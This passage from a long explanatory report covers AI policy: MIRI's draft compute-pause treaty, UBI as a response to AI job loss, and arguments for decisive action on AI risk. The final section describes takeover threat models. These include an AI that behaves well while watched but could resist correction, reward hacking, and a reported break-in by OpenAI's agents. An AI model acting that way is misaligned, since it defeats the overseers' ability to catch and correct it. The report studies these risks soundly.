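If a single careless project can cause a catastrophe, one country outside the agreement may be enough to defeat it. MIRI concedes that a pause without global coverage cannot fully remove the risk. It adds that partial membership would make the most responsible countries slow down while reckless ones continued. Researchers might move to countries without restrictions, and members might secretly send work there. Companies in those countries could undercut competitors that pay for compliance and then lobby their governments not to join.

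MIRI would mainly rely on denying AI hardware to countries outside the treaty. If the United States, China and their close allies join, MIRI believes it would be virtually impossible for any other country to make state-of-the-art AI chips. Outsiders' existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete. Members would offer supervised access to their computing clusters as a reward for joining. They would also threaten trade restrictions, arrests of researchers who moved abroad to do banned work and, in extreme cases, sabotage.

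This works fairly well for a country that has few chips and depends on trade, but not for China, which is building its own supply chain. The plan therefore depends on an agreement between the United States and China, which have little trust in each other. If China refused to join, the plan would be little more than the export controls the United States already has, and American companies would be the only major developers that had stopped.

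MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how other countries can respond to a dangerous programme. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, and built the weapons despite severe sanctions. In their notes on the draft, Scher and colleagues accept that the consequences were not enough to stop it. The compute treaty would have to be more effective, because by MIRI's reasoning the world would not survive even one unaligned superintelligence, whereas it has so far survived a nuclear-armed North Korea.

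### Bans on research that inspectors cannot see

Algorithm research is harder to detect than a data centre, which needs buildings and a great deal of electricity, because a better algorithm can begin as a few lines of mathematics. Scher and colleagues therefore propose monitoring the researchers. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be essential to frontier work. Governments could interview these staff, check where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Treaty members would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum.

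Beyond that group, about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of the field. Scher and colleagues expect determined intelligence services to notice a project with many researchers and chips, but they admit that a new approach to AI might need only a few people and ordinary hardware.

The treaty's other safeguard is to check approved training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would suggest that somebody had done banned research. This would catch only developers careless enough to use the discovery in a run that inspectors could see. A ban would still slow the field considerably, because most researchers want legal jobs and want to publish their work. It would not stop a government that hired a small team and kept its work secret.

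Interviews would also miss research done by AI. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to check whether someone is training a new model than to check that an existing one is not doing dangerous research. As models take over more of the work, a secret project would need fewer people, so there would be fewer potential whistleblowers.

If a member became suspicious, it could request a *challenge inspection*, a visit to the suspected site with 24 hours' notice. Under the draft, the Executive Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could veto a visit to its own territory. Each could still rely on its own spies and on the inspectors stationed at declared facilities, and a refusal would look suspicious. But after a refusal, the accuser would have to choose between tolerating a possible violation and acting against another nuclear power.

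### Who decides when the pause is over

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions: a years-long record of success in alignment research, expert agreement that alignment methods work for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored project to continue development cautiously. The details remain open to debate, and the Executive Council would make the final decision.

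When Sanders called for a pause, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked, "Pause to do what?" Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026) reports Patel's argument that a halt could make an AI takeover more likely. Scher and colleagues would answer that the time is mainly for alignment research. But they also expect much harder alignment problems to appear only in more advanced systems, which researchers would not have during the pause. Years of success with weaker models might therefore be poor evidence that the same methods would work on superintelligence. The global project would presumably have to test the methods on stronger systems, which would mean taking some of the risk the pause was meant to avoid.

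Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for guidance in earlier treaties on weapons and the environment. None set criteria for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose, and they mainly covered early withdrawal by members. Finke then graded possible conditions for relaxing an AI agreement. In the table, "accuracy" means how well a condition tracks the real danger, and "sovereignty" means how much freedom it leaves governments.

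| Condition | Accuracy | Ease of verification | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A member cites extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

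The grades are one researcher's judgement, but they show a trade-off. The most accurate condition, progress in safety, is harder to verify than a calendar date. People would also try to manipulate the evidence. Companies wanting to resume would work to satisfy the wording of the condition, and someone who wanted the pause to continue could deliberately cause an AI incident.

Even honest tests can mislead. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected AI system, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

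Finke recommends that governments impose limits first and settle the exit conditions later, an approach partly borrowed from the ozone treaty. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could leave with four months' notice, because the fastest frontier data centre took that long to build. This would give members some chance to keep up with a country outside the agreement.

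The MIRI draft makes leaving much harder. It has no end date, and a member would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters before leaving. If the United States and China disagreed about whether AI had become safe, the restrictions would stay. Under Finke's plan the same disagreement would probably end them, so a government eager to resume development could refuse every proposal and wait. Under the MIRI draft, a government that benefited from the pause could use much the same tactic to prolong it indefinitely.

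People who think superintelligence would bring enormous benefits see an indefinite pause as a disaster in itself. Forum contributor wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that investment would collapse during a pause and that development would be hard to restart. That may exaggerate the collapse, since the MIRI draft would still let companies sell access to existing models. But few investors would pay for larger data centres without knowing when anyone could use them for training.

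Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, would let a citizens' assembly decide the pace of frontier AI. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of governments and AI laboratories. The October 2025 statement also made public support a condition for lifting a ban, whereas the MIRI draft gives the public no formal role. An assembly could show what people want, but under the draft the United States and China would still have to agree before anything changed.

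## Universal basic income as the answer to AI job loss

Advocates of universal basic income assume that AI will stay under control and do people's jobs well, and ask how those people will pay the rent.

*Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reported that AI had not caused mass unemployment by late October, but there are early signs of trouble. The *Economic Policy Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) cites American research showing weaker employment growth for entry-level workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Some economists expect modest productivity gains, while others describe scenarios in which output doubles and wages collapse. UBI is mainly an answer to the second possibility.

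### How it is meant to work

Companies use AI to produce more with fewer workers. Income that used to go to wages goes instead to the owners of the companies, chips and data centres. The government taxes part of that income and pays everyone the same amount:

payment per adult = tax rate × taxed income ÷ number of adults

If AI doubled taxable income, the same tax rate would fund a payment twice as large. A society that could barely afford a basic income today might therefore afford a comfortable one later.

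A universal payment also spares officials from deciding who lost a job to AI, which is hard to establish when a company stops hiring. Existing benefit systems handle sudden demand badly. During the pandemic, many American states took months to set up emergency unemployment benefits and made billions of dollars in improper payments, according to Anthropic. But paying everyone means that much of the money goes to people who still have good jobs.

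### Who backs it, and who has moved on

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was for years one of the AI industry's best-known backers of universal basic income. He put $14 million into a trial, according to Yahoo Finance's *Sam Altman Put $14M Into Studying Universal Basic Income* (2026). In 2021 he proposed a national fund, financed by a yearly 2.5% tax on the value of large companies and private land. He estimated that within a decade the fund could pay every American adult about $13,500 a year.

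By April 2026, Sam Altman had become less enthusiastic about cash payments. In an interview quoted by Weeks in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, he said a fixed payment "does not get at what we're really going to need". He now prefers collective ownership of either shares or compute. In the compute version, each person would receive an allotment of AI computing power to use, sell or give away. Weeks objects that such private schemes could make people depend on companies for what they should receive as citizens.

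In a policy paper the same month, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would invest partly in AI companies and could pay the returns to citizens. It also suggested taxes on automated labour and trials of a 32-hour week (The Next Web, 2026). Futurism objected that such a fund would tie people's welfare to the technology industry's booms and busts. Holding a diversified range of assets, as OpenAI proposed, would reduce that risk, but a crash in AI shares would still lower the fund's value.

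Elon Musk calls for a "universal high income", paid by federal cheque, as the best response to unemployment caused by AI (Rajan, 2026, *On UBI, UBW, and UEW*). He expects work to become optional within 10 to 20 years and thinks nobody will need to save money (Knight, 2026, *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*).

Anthropic holds UBI in reserve and would begin with investment accounts for all Americans, expanding the accounts in which the federal government already makes a first deposit at birth. The accounts could hold shares in AI companies, and savers could withdraw money to retrain or move. They need to start early because investments take time to grow, and Anthropic concedes that they could not make up for permanent job losses that come soon. Its early measures also include wage insurance. American evidence suggests that this can pay for itself by getting people back to work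 sooner, though studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

Politicians have mostly proposed dividends, jobs or better unemployment benefits:

- Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the public a 50% stake in the largest American AI companies. The resulting $7 trillion fund would pay each person about $1,000 a year, according to McNeal (2026), in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, called the plan a "stupidity tax", as Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*, reported.
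- James Talarico made an "AI dividend" the centre of his 2026 Senate campaign in Texas and described the payments as royalties on human ingenuity, according to Knight (2026), in *Texas Senate Nominee James Talarico Puts an “AI Dividend” at the Center*.
- Senate Democrats led by Ron Wyden want unemployment benefits to last 52 weeks once unemployment reaches 8.5%. The usual maximum is 26 weeks.
- Another bill would tax AI tokens, the small units of text that models process, and spend the money on jobs in construction, child care and elder care if AI causes mass unemployment. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, describes it.

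President Trump has also talked about "giving back something to the public" (Fortune, 2026) and has confirmed discussing a public stake with Altman.

### What $12,000 a year would cost

The United States has about 270 million adults. Paying each of them $12,000 a year would cost $3.24 trillion, before any savings on other benefits. Each payment would still be below the official poverty line for someone living alone, which is about $16,000.

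The federal government spent $6.8 trillion in the first eleven months of the 2026 fiscal year and collected $4.8 trillion, according to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Hits $2 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). The basic income would therefore cost nearly half as much as the government spent in those months, when it was already borrowing $2 trillion.

The cost looks more manageable as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *12-Month Deficit Totals $1.7 Trillion, Debt Approaches 100% of GDP* reports a 2025 deficit of $1.78 trillion, or 5.9% of GDP. These figures imply a GDP of about $30 trillion, so the payments would take 10.8% of it.

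Much of that money would go back to the people who paid it. If the government added a flat 10.8% tax on all income, an adult with an income of $50,000 would pay $5,400 and receive $12,000, a gain of $6,600. Someone with about $111,000 would break even, and people with more would lose money. The net transfer between people would be much smaller than $3.24 trillion, but the government would still have to collect the full tax, and some people would work less or hide income to avoid it.

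Sanders's wealth fund would pay out 5% of its value each year. At that rate, a fund would need about $65 trillion to give every adult the same $12,000, more than nine times the size of his. OpenAI has discussed donating 1% to 5% of its shares, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. The larger stake was worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation, according to Gooya News' *دنیای بدون شغل* (2026). A 5% yearly payout from it would be about $8 per adult. Altman wants other AI companies to give as much, but even several such stakes would fund only a token payment unless the companies became far more valuable.

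### Paying for it when wages shrink

The government would need this money just as its main source of revenue was shrinking. Between October 2025 and April 2026, individual income and payroll taxes supplied $2.83 trillion of the $3.32 trillion in federal receipts, or 85%, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026). Two-thirds of all receipts were withheld taxes, most of which employers deduct from wages. Anthropic points out that the United States taxes labour much more heavily than capital, so tax revenue would lag behind the economy as income moved from workers to owners.

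Wages and benefits currently make up roughly half of national income, or about $15 trillion. The table shows the extra tax rate that would pay for the $12,000, first from labour income alone and then from all income.

| Labour income | Total income | Rate on labour alone | Rate on all income |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 trillion | $30 trillion | 22% | 11% |
| $7.5 trillion | $30 trillion | 43% | 11% |
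| $3.75 trillion | $30 trillion | 86% | 11% |
| $7.5 trillion | $60 trillion | 43% | 5% |

If most workers lose their wages, a tax on wages cannot fund a basic income, but a tax on all income keeps it affordable, and it becomes cheap if AI doubles the economy.

The second row leaves out lost tax revenue. If wages halved, the government would lose about a third of its present revenue, or some $1.75 trillion a year. It would need about $5 trillion a year to replace the lost taxes and pay the basic income. Raising that from the $22.5 trillion that would then go to capital would require an extra tax of about 22%, less whatever existing taxes collected from the owners' new income. In practice the rate would have to be higher, because part of capital income only replaces worn-out equipment and companies can move profits abroad.

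Anthropic lists higher capital gains taxes, consumption taxes and levies on AI use as possible sources of funding, but has not yet endorsed any of them for this scenario. The government might also have to pay for a basic income before most of the promised abundance arrived. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). At that pace it would take more than 16 years to double, and jobs could disappear sooner.

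### What the cash trials found

Researchers have tested regular payments in rich and poor countries. None of these four trials found that people stopped working in large numbers.

| Trial | Recipients | Payment | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenResearch, United States, 2020–23 | 1,000 low-income adults aged 21 to 40 | $1,000 a month for three years | About 1.3 hours less a week |
| GiveDirectly, Kenya, from 2018 | Adults in 195 villages | About $0.75 a day for two or twelve years, or about $500 at once | No overall fall; a shift from wage work to self-employment |
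| Finland, 2017–18 | 2,000 unemployed people aged 25 to 58 | €560 a month for two years | About six more days worked in the second year |
| Germany, 2021–24 | 122 people aged 21 to 40 living alone | €1,200 a month for three years | No clear change |

The OpenResearch trial, which Altman helped to fund, is the closest to the $12,000 proposal. Its researchers recruited 3,000 people in Texas and Illinois and chose 1,000 of them at random to receive the full payment. The other 2,000 received $50 a month as a comparison group. According to the first results, published in 2024, the payment reduced recipients' earnings by about $1,500 a year relative to the comparison group and made them two percentage points less likely to be in the labour force. They spent more on food, rent and helping relatives. Their stress fell in the first year, but the improvement then faded.

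Recipients still wanted jobs. Yahoo Finance reported that many associated unemployment with guilt or frustration, and that one used the money to take a temporary pay cut for a job with better prospects. This suggests that cash helps people look for better work as long as such work exists.

Finland tested something narrower, since the €560 roughly matched the unemployment benefit that recipients already had, but they could keep it after finding a job. The small rise in employment is hard to interpret because the government tightened the rules for other unemployed people during the second year. Recipients reported higher life satisfaction than the comparison group (7.3 out of 10 against 6.8), but fewer than a third of recipients answered the survey.

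The Kenyan trial has the most ambitious design. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, paid every adult in the chosen villages, and researchers compared these villages with 100 that received nothing. After two years, people who expected ten more years of payments had started more businesses than people whose payments were about to end, although both groups had received the same amount. A promise of future income evidently changes what people do with the money they have now.

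The German results, published in 2025, are the most recent of the four. Recipients kept working about 40 hours a week and saved much of the money. They were a small group of young, single people, and they knew the payments would stop after three years.

### What a trial cannot show

A three-year trial is weak evidence about permanent payments, because few people abandon a career for money that will soon run out. The twelve-year payments in Kenyan villages are closer to permanent, but farmers and traders there face very different choices from American office workers.

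Trials also leave out the taxes. The money came from donors or governments outside the group, so nobody had to give up 11% of their income to fund their neighbours' payments. With a thousand recipients scattered over two states, landlords had no reason to raise rents or employers to change wages, as they might under a national scheme.

The greatest limitation of the trials is that they all took place where most people could find paid work and recipients could return to it. In an economy with little paid work, the usual worry that cash makes people lazy would hardly matter, because employers would not need the hours. The important questions would be whether people could live well for decades without jobs and whether governments would keep paying them, neither of which can be tested by a randomised trial in today's economy.

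Alaska offers some evidence on the effects of permanent payments. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. Economists who compared Alaska with similar states found no fall in overall employment, though part-time work increased. But the dividend, often between $1,000 and $2,000, is far too small to live on.

### One tool and five targets

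In the 1950s, the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen worked out that a government needs at least as many independent tools as it has targets. Under this principle, called *Tinbergen's rule*, a single policy usually cannot meet several goals.

Suppose a government controls only the size of a payment, *x*, and wants to bring two outcomes, *y*₁ and *y*₂, to target levels. The payment affects them by different amounts, so *y*₁ = *a*₁*x* and *y*₂ = *a*₂*x*. Setting *x* to reach the first target also fixes *y*₂, which will reach its own target only by luck. A second tool helps if it affects the two outcomes in a different proportion. A tax rebate that gave every adult the same amount of cash would not help, because it would be equivalent to increasing *x*.

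In the debate about AI and jobs, people have at least five targets in mind.

| Target | Does cash reach it? | A tool aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| Income for people without wages | Yes | Basic income |
| Bargaining power | Partly, while employers need workers | Shares with voting rights |
| Work and status | Barely | Public jobs, shorter working weeks |
| A tax base that survives falling wages | No | Taxes on capital or AI use |
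| People in countries without AI firms | No, if payments stop at the border | International transfers |

Cash gives workers some bargaining power. Someone with $1,000 a month can refuse a bad job or stay on strike longer. This power disappears when the employer can replace the striker with software.

The last target gets little attention in American proposals. A call-centre worker in Manila may lose a job to a model owned by a company in San Francisco. Even a generous American basic income would not help that worker, and the Philippine government can't easily tax the company. Anthropic cites an International Labour Organization figure that only 52% of the world's population has any form of social protection.

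Tinbergen's rule is weaker than it first looks. It concerns hitting exact targets, but a government may be content to get several of them above a minimum, which one large payment might sometimes achieve. A basic income also comes with a tax, which is a second tool. A tax on AI companies could protect the tax base while the payment supported incomes. These two tools still don't address work, status or foreign workers, so the rule is a good argument against the strong claim for UBI, but it doesn't count against the modest one.

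Adding policies can also create conflicts between them. Wage insurance rewards people for staying in work, which makes sense during a temporary shock. But Anthropic warns that such measures could make matters worse if demand for labour never recovers, because they strengthen a link between work and income that society may then need to loosen. It expects some of them to be phased out in that case.

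### Whether the payments would last

Rudolf Laine and Luke Drago, who write about the politics of advanced AI, doubt that people could rely on a basic income. Governments have looked after their citizens partly out of conviction and partly because they needed them. Educated, healthy workers made a country richer and its army stronger, and they could bring the country to a halt by going on strike.

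AI that replaces labour would remove that second motive. A state could get its revenue from AI companies and its strength from automated weapons. Spending on people would become a cost that rival states might avoid, and people would depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled the AI. Laine and Drago call this the *intelligence curse*, after the resource curse, in which governments that rely on oil revenue have less reason to invest in their people. Laine adds that only about 13% of the world's population lives in a liberal democracy, where voters might protect the payments.

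Supporters of basic income reply that those in power would still have reasons to pay for it. Knight, writing for the Basic Income Earth Network, says AI leaders want a basic income to maintain demand and political stability. Maintaining demand is a weak reason in the extreme case that Laine and Drago describe, since companies could sell to each other, to governments and to wealthy owners. Political stability is a better reason, at least while an angry population can still threaten a government.

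The most persuasive reply is that voters would protect the payment. Retired people do little paid work, yet governments rarely dare to cut their pensions, because pensioners vote and younger people expect to become pensioners. A payment to everyone would have even more defenders. If Laine and Drago are right that people are losing leverage, that is also a reason to pass the law soon.

Alaska's experience supports both sides. Its residents have little to do with producing the oil that funds their dividend, and the dividend has survived for more than four decades. But its size has depended on politics. The governor cut it by about half in 2016, when oil revenue fell, and later dividends have usually been smaller than the original formula would give. Losing half the payment would be a disaster for someone with no other income.

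Laine and Drago want to keep people economically useful for as long as possible, with AI tools that make workers more productive and with widely shared control of the technology. They also want stronger democratic institutions. Wider share ownership might help, but their argument applies to it too, since a government that no longer needs its citizens could tax or seize their shares as easily as it could stop their basic income payments.

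### Nixon's Family Assistance Plan

Passing the law while workers have leverage is also difficult. The United States came closest to a national income guarantee in 1969, when unemployment was low and unions were strong. President Richard Nixon proposed the *Family Assistance Plan*, which would have guaranteed $1,600 a year, about $14,000 in today's money, to a family of four with no other income.

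It was not a universal basic income. Only families with children could receive it, most adults who were able to work had to accept work or training, and the payment shrank as earnings rose. A family could earn $720 without losing anything and then lost 50 cents of every further dollar, so the payment reached zero at $3,920:

1,600 − 0.5 × (3,920 − 720) = 0

The House of Representatives passed the plan in April 1970 by 243 votes to 155, but the Senate Finance Committee rejected it. Conservatives disliked guaranteeing an income to people who could work. The National Welfare Rights Organization, which represented people on benefits, thought the $1,600 guarantee insultingly low and campaigned for $5,500. Some northern states already paid more than $1,600, so their recipients had little to gain. In parts of the South, the guarantee would have raised incomes enough to alarm employers who relied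 on cheap labour.

Nixon's administration tried again with a $2,400 guarantee that would replace food stamps. The House passed it in 1971, but the Senate dropped it the following year. Most legislators agreed that the welfare system was bad, but those who wanted a larger payment and those who wanted stricter work rules could not agree on a replacement. A basic income for people displaced by AI would face similar disputes over the amount and the conditions.

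Congress did keep one part of the 1972 bill, Supplemental Security Income, which guarantees a minimum income to poor people who are elderly, blind or disabled. The federal government still pays it.

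## The case that small steps are not enough

One surviving piece of Nixon's plan still helps millions of people, and part of an income support plan is usually better than nothing. But people who favour decisive action on AI argue that a partial solution to some problems may achieve nothing.

### Goals with a threshold

Political scientists in the 1970s mostly thought of policy as a series of small adjustments, with benefits that governments hand out piecemeal. Schulman (1975) argued in *Nonincremental Policy Making* that some policies are indivisible, using American manned space flight as the example. Doubling spending on school meals can feed roughly twice as many children, but paying for half a moon landing produces no landing. NASA's share of the federal budget peaked at more than 4% in 1966, three years before anyone walked on the moon.

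According to the bookseller Powell's, Schulman argued in a later book that many public programmes may fail because their resources do not match the scale of the goal. The book also covers the special hazards of very large schemes.

Apollo needed a huge commitment, but its engineers still learned by trial. NASA flew two earlier series of crewed spacecraft and then four crewed Apollo missions before attempting a landing. After a fire on the launch pad killed three astronauts in 1967, engineers redesigned the capsule.

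Development economics has a similar idea, the *big push*. Paul Rosenstein-Rodan argued in 1943 that a poor country might have to build many industries at once, because each factory's workers are the other factories' customers. Suppose a factory costs $100 million a year to run and earns $60 million from existing customers, plus $10 million for every other new factory whose workers buy its goods.

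| New factories | Revenue of each | Profit of each | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60 million | −$40 million | −$40 million |
| 3 | $80 million | −$20 million | −$60 million |
| 5 | $100 million | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | $150 million | $50 million | $500 million |

With fewer than five factories, everyone loses money, and three factories together lose more than one does. An investor who built one factory and waited for the results before building another would conclude that factories are unprofitable. This is a problem for incrementalism, because even a fair small trial would lead to the wrong conclusion about the large scheme.

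Evidence that real countries work this way is weaker. The economist William Easterly found little sign that poor countries escape poverty through a big push of foreign aid. A country may also be able to avoid the threshold by exporting, since a factory that sells abroad does not need local customers.

Sweden's switch from driving on the left to the right is a cleaner case, because a road where a tenth of the drivers have switched is far more dangerous than one where nobody has. On 3 September 1967, all traffic stopped at ten to five in the morning, drivers crossed to the other side, and at five they started again. Some 83% of voters had rejected the change in a 1955 referendum, but parliament approved it in 1963, and officials spent four years preparing signs, buses and drivers. Accidents fell at first, probably because people drove carefully, and returned to their usual level within about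 two years.

When Sweden switched to driving on the right, its government had authority over the country's roads, and several other countries had already made the same change. Governments considering a worldwide halt to AI have neither advantage.

Yudkowsky and other advocates of decisive action say a measure must cover every developer, since they think one careless project is enough for disaster. Whether they are right that partial measures achieve little depends on how dangerous each project is. Suppose each of ten developers has an independent 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 99.9%. Stopping five developers lowers it only to 97%, and stopping nine still leaves 50%. But if each developer has a 1% chance, stopping five roughly halves the total risk, from 9.6% to 4.9%. People who disagree about whether partial measures help may really disagree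 about how hard alignment is.

### The first critical try

Steam boilers became safe partly because many early ones exploded and engineers studied the wreckage. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that nobody will be able to do this with superintelligence, because developers have to align it correctly on the "first critical try". Earlier tries are not critical, since people survive them and can fix what went wrong. His argument has four premises:

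1. Above some level of ability, an AI could defeat any human attempt to stop or correct it.
2. Somebody will run an AI above that level.
3. If that AI is misaligned, it will use its abilities against people, who will not get a second attempt.
4. Tests on weaker AIs cannot establish that alignment methods will work above that level.

If all four are true, the methods have to work the first time anyone's life depends on them.

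Critics mostly attack the fourth premise. Weaker systems already fail in ways people can learn from. For example, people could investigate what had gone wrong after the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. If ability grows gradually, the last harmless AI should closely resemble the first dangerous one, and most of what researchers learned from the harmless AI should apply to the dangerous one.

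Yudkowsky's supporters answer that the two systems would differ most importantly in whether they could succeed at a takeover. A weaker AI could not, so even a badly misaligned one may behave well while people can still catch it. A cashier who never steals in front of the manager might behave differently when alone with the only key to the vault. Researchers who correct the failures they can see may also leave hidden ones in place and become overconfident.

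Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and pioneered training AI on human feedback, thinks current repairs will help for the next few generations of models (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). These repairs include better automated graders and fixes for *reward hacking*, in which an AI earns a high score without doing what the task was meant to achieve. But he doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. Several approaches together might do better, if they don't all fail for the same reason.

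The point of no return may also be less distinct than "first try" suggests. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects people to gradually lose the ability to change course, rather than lose it at one identifiable moment. A gradual loss would give them more chances to react but make it harder to know which try was the critical one.

The argument supports a halt better than a pivotal act, which would itself involve a critical try. A halt would postpone that try until researchers know more.

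### Small risks over many years

Even if no single try is critical, a small risk that never goes away eventually becomes a large one. If the chance of disaster in any year is *r*, the chance of getting through that year is 1 − *r*. The chance of at least one disaster in *T* years is therefore

1 − (1 − *r*)^*T*

If the risk of disaster is 1% each year, the chance of getting through 50 years without one is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605, so the chance of disaster in that time is about 39%.

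| Yearly risk | 10 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 39% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% |

Cutting the yearly risk from 1% to 0.5% would be a considerable success, but the cumulative risk would still reach 39%, in 100 years instead of 50. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity needs what he calls existential security, a condition in which the risk is low and stays low.

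The calculation assumes a constant risk, and the result changes a great deal if the risk rises or falls. If safety work cut a 1% annual risk by a tenth every year, the cumulative risk would stay below 10% however long people waited. If more capable models raised the annual risk by a tenth every year, the total would pass 40% within 19 years. Accumulated risk is therefore a good argument against measures that governments adopt once and then leave alone, but a much weaker one against a series of small steps that keeps reducing the danger.

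The same calculation applies to a permanent treaty. A treaty with a 2% chance of collapsing each year has a 64% chance of collapsing within 50 years. A one-off act might end the danger permanently, but it would carry its own risk at the start. If that risk were 20%, it would be lower than the total risk from 50 years at a constant 1% a year, but higher than the total if the yearly risk started at 1% and fell by a tenth each year.

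### How much time is left

People can learn by trial and error only if they have time to notice and correct mistakes. In November 2026, several forecasters concluded that there was much less time than they had thought.

Their main new evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It studied internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

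The estimate is uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. The figure also depends on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports results from 1.1 to 2.9 for different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and 1.4 when the analysis includes other laboratories' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check all the reasoning. Still, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

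A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change in how fast researchers work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates it in three steps:

1. If training runs grow no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour. Two to three times the output then requires four to nine times the labour.
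3. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the figure to perhaps ten.

Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up. Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to a time warp in which each researcher experiences ten days for every day outside. Overall progress speeds up by much less than that because experiments still require computing power. But if a legislature needs two years to pass a law and review its effects, developers working at METR's estimated pace would make four years of progress at the old rate in that time.

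Late recognition also reduces the time available to act. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A plan that relies on such thresholds works only if someone notices the crossing in time.

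The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its mind quickly. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter forecasts than before. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, then gave a 50% chance of a *superhuman AI researcher* before 2029. The term roughly means an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

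By 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected such an AI to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They estimated from METR's results that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of happening by then. They published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors, but thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions. Their forecast had shifted this far in only three months, so it could also shift back.

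Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. He and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about how likely a *software-only singularity* is, meaning recursive self-improvement that continues without more chips or much new real-world data. In the conversation *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, and he thinks it is too early to pause.

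The table compares how much time these estimates leave for trial and error, counting from December 2026 and allowing two years for each round of lawmaking and review.

| Estimate | What it implies for learning by trial |
|---|---|
| METR: progress at twice the earlier pace | Half as long to study each advance before the next |
| Lifland and colleagues: superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | At most 13 months, too short for even one round |
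| Erdil: full automation around 2040 | About six rounds, with a 10–20% chance of far fewer |

Erdil's forecast leaves room for a gradual approach, but a 10–20% chance of an intelligence explosion within three years is still a large risk to leave out of a plan. Patel found that both men thought society needed a plan in either case. Mowshowitz, who puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, rejects any plan that assumes more time than that, and any plan that would fail with no fallback if the crucial events came later.

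Faster AI might also speed up safety research, allowing more trials in the same time. Patel describes the hope that AIs will work out how to align superintelligence during the acceleration. People would then have to judge the AIs' solution before they knew whether they could trust the AIs that produced it.

### Whether AI is an exception

Critics of decisive action often appeal to general experience. One participant in a LessWrong discussion said that people mostly don't make complex systems safe through heroic changes. The participant admitted that armed police could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room, but said that engineers get most of a nuclear plant's safety from many layers of protection. The participant also challenged others to name a single pivotal act from the past three billion years.

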